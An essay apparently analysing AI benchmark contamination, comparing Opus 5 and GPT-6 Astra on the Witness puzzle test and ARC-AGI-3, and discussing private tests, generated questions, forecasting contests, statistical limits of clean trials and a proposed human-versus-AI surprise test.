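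Guanghan Ning's puzzle test, Witness, better shows how much familiarity with a format might matter. The player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. Ning's team built Witness with ARC-AGI-3's software and used nearly the same efficiency score, but kept the test games private.

Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, but the Witness results don't reveal what data Anthropic used.

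Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall.

In September 2026, Ning, Liu and colleagues published results in *Witness* that allow a closer comparison. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

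| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5 | 30.2 | 20 |
| Witness, raw grid and little other help | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Witness, raw grid with notes and a record of attempts | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
| Witness, the same help and a clear text version of the board | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |

With a clear text version of the board, Opus 5 scored only about a third higher than Opus 4.8. Its advantage was much larger when both models had to read a raw grid, as they do in ARC-AGI-3. So much of the improvement seems to be in reading this kind of screen rather than in working out rules. That could come from practice with the format or from generally better spatial perception. The ratio of 20 also exaggerates the difference, because Opus 4.8 scored so close to zero.

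OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did worse on Witness, scoring 27.6, compared with 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, which also let it keep notes. It could play once it knew the rules, since written rules raised its score on Ning's public validation games from 63.7 to 98.6.

Witness doesn't show that Astra is worse than people at these games. The human reference comes from successful plays by members of Ning's team who hadn't seen the rules, and it doesn't include a success rate for ordinary people. But Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't extend to every unfamiliar puzzle.

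### Practice is also how people learn

A model that practises on many puzzles and gets better at new ones has learned something useful. Pilots practise stalls, which nobody considers cheating, and the people who played the ARC-AGI-3 games had presumably played other games before.

Ning and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public parameters, on 22 games. Its score on 17 private games, whose rules weren't in the training set, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests, with tasks such as breaking ciphers and discovering physical laws. So some of what it learned carried over to tasks it hadn't trained on. But it had played each training game about 240 times, and its score on the private games was still very low. A smaller model didn't improve with the same training.

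A haulage firm that worries about floods is better off with a self-driving van that has been trained on them. But that training makes the van's score on a flood test weaker evidence of how it would handle a landslide, and the same is true of a driver who has taken a course on floods. A test of how either handles surprises in general has to include kinds of surprise that neither has practised.

### Keeping the questions private

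Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has been moving its Intelligence Index towards private tests. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that private material made up 40% of the index's weighting, double the previous share, to make the index harder to game. Version 5 followed on 28 October and raised the share to 60%, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report. The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fit that figure:

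15 + 15 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 60%.

This is 60% of the weighting, not of the questions, and for some tests only the answers are secret.

IT之家 reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open-source one grew from 3 points to 12 after the change. It counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-source, but the developer hadn't yet released that model's parameters. The best models with public parameters were 26 points behind the leader. The site argues that private questions removed inflated scores. That may partly explain the wider gap, but version 5 also gave much more weight to work by agents, so the gap could reflect weaker skills at that work as well as contamination.

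Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used tests in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in a set of maths questions to 42% in GSM8K. Outside researchers could check those questions because they were public, but with a private test they have to trust the owner.

The owner also has to send the questions to the company whose model it is testing, since most leading models run only on their developers' computers. ARC Prize requires these companies not to keep any of the data. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms included keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days. The Decoder later cited an ARC Prize figure of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models. The dispute shows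 that a developer's data policy can delay an independent test.

### Generating new questions

A program can write new questions faster than old ones leak. To make a Witness game, Ning's pipeline starts with an idea for a rule and generates two independent versions of the code that checks it. If the two versions still accept different paths after revisions, the pipeline discards the rule. It also checks that the rule excludes some paths and differs from earlier rules. It then designs levels and discards those that random play or simple tricks could solve. These filters rejected 97% of candidate levels and left 760.

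Generating levels with a program costs less than paying people to design every one, but the program can only vary what its designers thought of varying. For example, every Witness game involves drawing a path on a grid. The pipeline also has a language model play each finished game without being given the rule, and discards rules that models can't learn. This removes broken games, but it may also remove the surprises that people could handle and models couldn't, which matter most for comparing the two.

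### Using each question once

Contests avoid leaks by using new questions every year. *ARC Prize 2025* mentions that an AI system scored 100% at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams. The problems were as new to the students as to the AI, so nobody could have memorised the solutions.

But researchers can't fairly use the same contest to test next year's model, and next year's problems may be easier or harder. The ICPC final also had only 12 problems, which is a small sample. Its format is decades old, so it tested new problems of a familiar kind. An event that surprised everyone would work only once, and its designers would have to invent another for each new model.

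### Asking about the future

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about an event that hasn't happened. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks for probabilities of future events, such as whether a share price will rise by a certain date. It scores them with the Brier score:

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened would score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who always said 50% would average 0.25. Lower scores are better. In October 2025, the institute gave scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A straight-line projection had models catching up around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

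The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and people. Its professional forecasters clearly beat the best bots in spring 2025. That summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a contest open to the public. These results, like the ForecastBench scores, predate the 2026 models and probably understate what AI can do now.

Forecasting contests give people and AI the same questions, but it takes weeks or months to find out who was right. The contests also measure how well people and AI predict events, not how well they respond to them. A driver who gives a 3% chance that a bridge will be closed still has to decide what to do if it is. And someone has to think of an event before asking about it, so the questions leave out whatever nobody imagined.

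### What a thousand clean trials prove

Even with perfectly fresh questions, statistics limit what a test can show. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is close to

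p ≈ 3/n.

A system that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could still fail 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a fleet that meets 10,000 surprises a day would fail 30 times a day. To lower that upper limit to 0.01%, the system would need to pass 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Each model in Ning's test made 1,700 attempts, but they covered only 17 games, with 20 levels per game and five runs per level. If a model either understands a game's rules or doesn't, the useful sample is closer to 17 than 1,700. Even a perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16% on new games.

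The bound also assumes that future cases resemble the trials. Imagine that 1% of the surprises a system will meet are unlike anything in the test, and that it might fail on all of them. After 1,000 clean trials, its overall failure rate could be as high as

0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.3%.

A million more clean trials of the same kind would only bring this down to about 1%. Reducing it further requires learning more about the unfamiliar cases, but nobody can sample events that no one has thought of.

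Tests of people have the same limit, since a driving test takes less than an hour and rarely includes a flood. But people resemble one another, so we can partly predict how a new driver will behave from a century of other people's driving. An older AI model's record is a less reliable guide to a new model. For example, Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 overall but did worse on one of Ning's games.

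### A test that would bear on the claim

A direct test of whether AI handles surprises as well as people do doesn't have to prove that the AI almost never fails. It has to compare the two. Office work would be a practical setting, because a person and an AI agent can do it on the same simulated computers. The test could work like this:

1. An independent team invents the surprises, partly from reports of real incidents. Developers don't learn in advance which kinds of work the test will cover. The team uses each surprise for one round of testing and then publishes it, so that others can check it for mistakes.
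2. Participants do ordinary jobs, and something changes partway through a few of them, at a random moment. Nobody says which jobs will change. Other participants do the same jobs without the change, to show how much the surprise itself lowers performance.
3. People and AI agents get the same information, tools and deadlines, and the same colleague to ask for help. The people do this kind of work for a living. The results include everyone who gives up.
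4. Half the obstacles are faults to repair and half are limits to respect, with enough clues for a careful worker to tell them apart.
5. Each participant gets two scores: one for recovering from faults and one for respecting limits. Stopping counts as a success when it is the right decision.

The two scores shouldn't be averaged, because a high one could hide a low one. Existing tests have some parts of such a test. In Artificial Analysis's index, one set of 657 private office tasks gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks any of the task's guardrails, however much of it the agent finishes. Another set lets agents abandon a task they conclude is impossible.

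The test would have to be large. If people recovered from 80% of faults and the AI from 85%, researchers would need about 900 attempts by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need at least as many again for the limits. If people began to expect surprises after three, each person could make only three attempts, so the faults alone would take 300 people. ARC Prize spent more than $10,000 running Opus 4.8 through 55 games, or over $180 a game. At that price, 900 attempts by one AI would cost more than $160,000, and the next model would need a new set of surprises.
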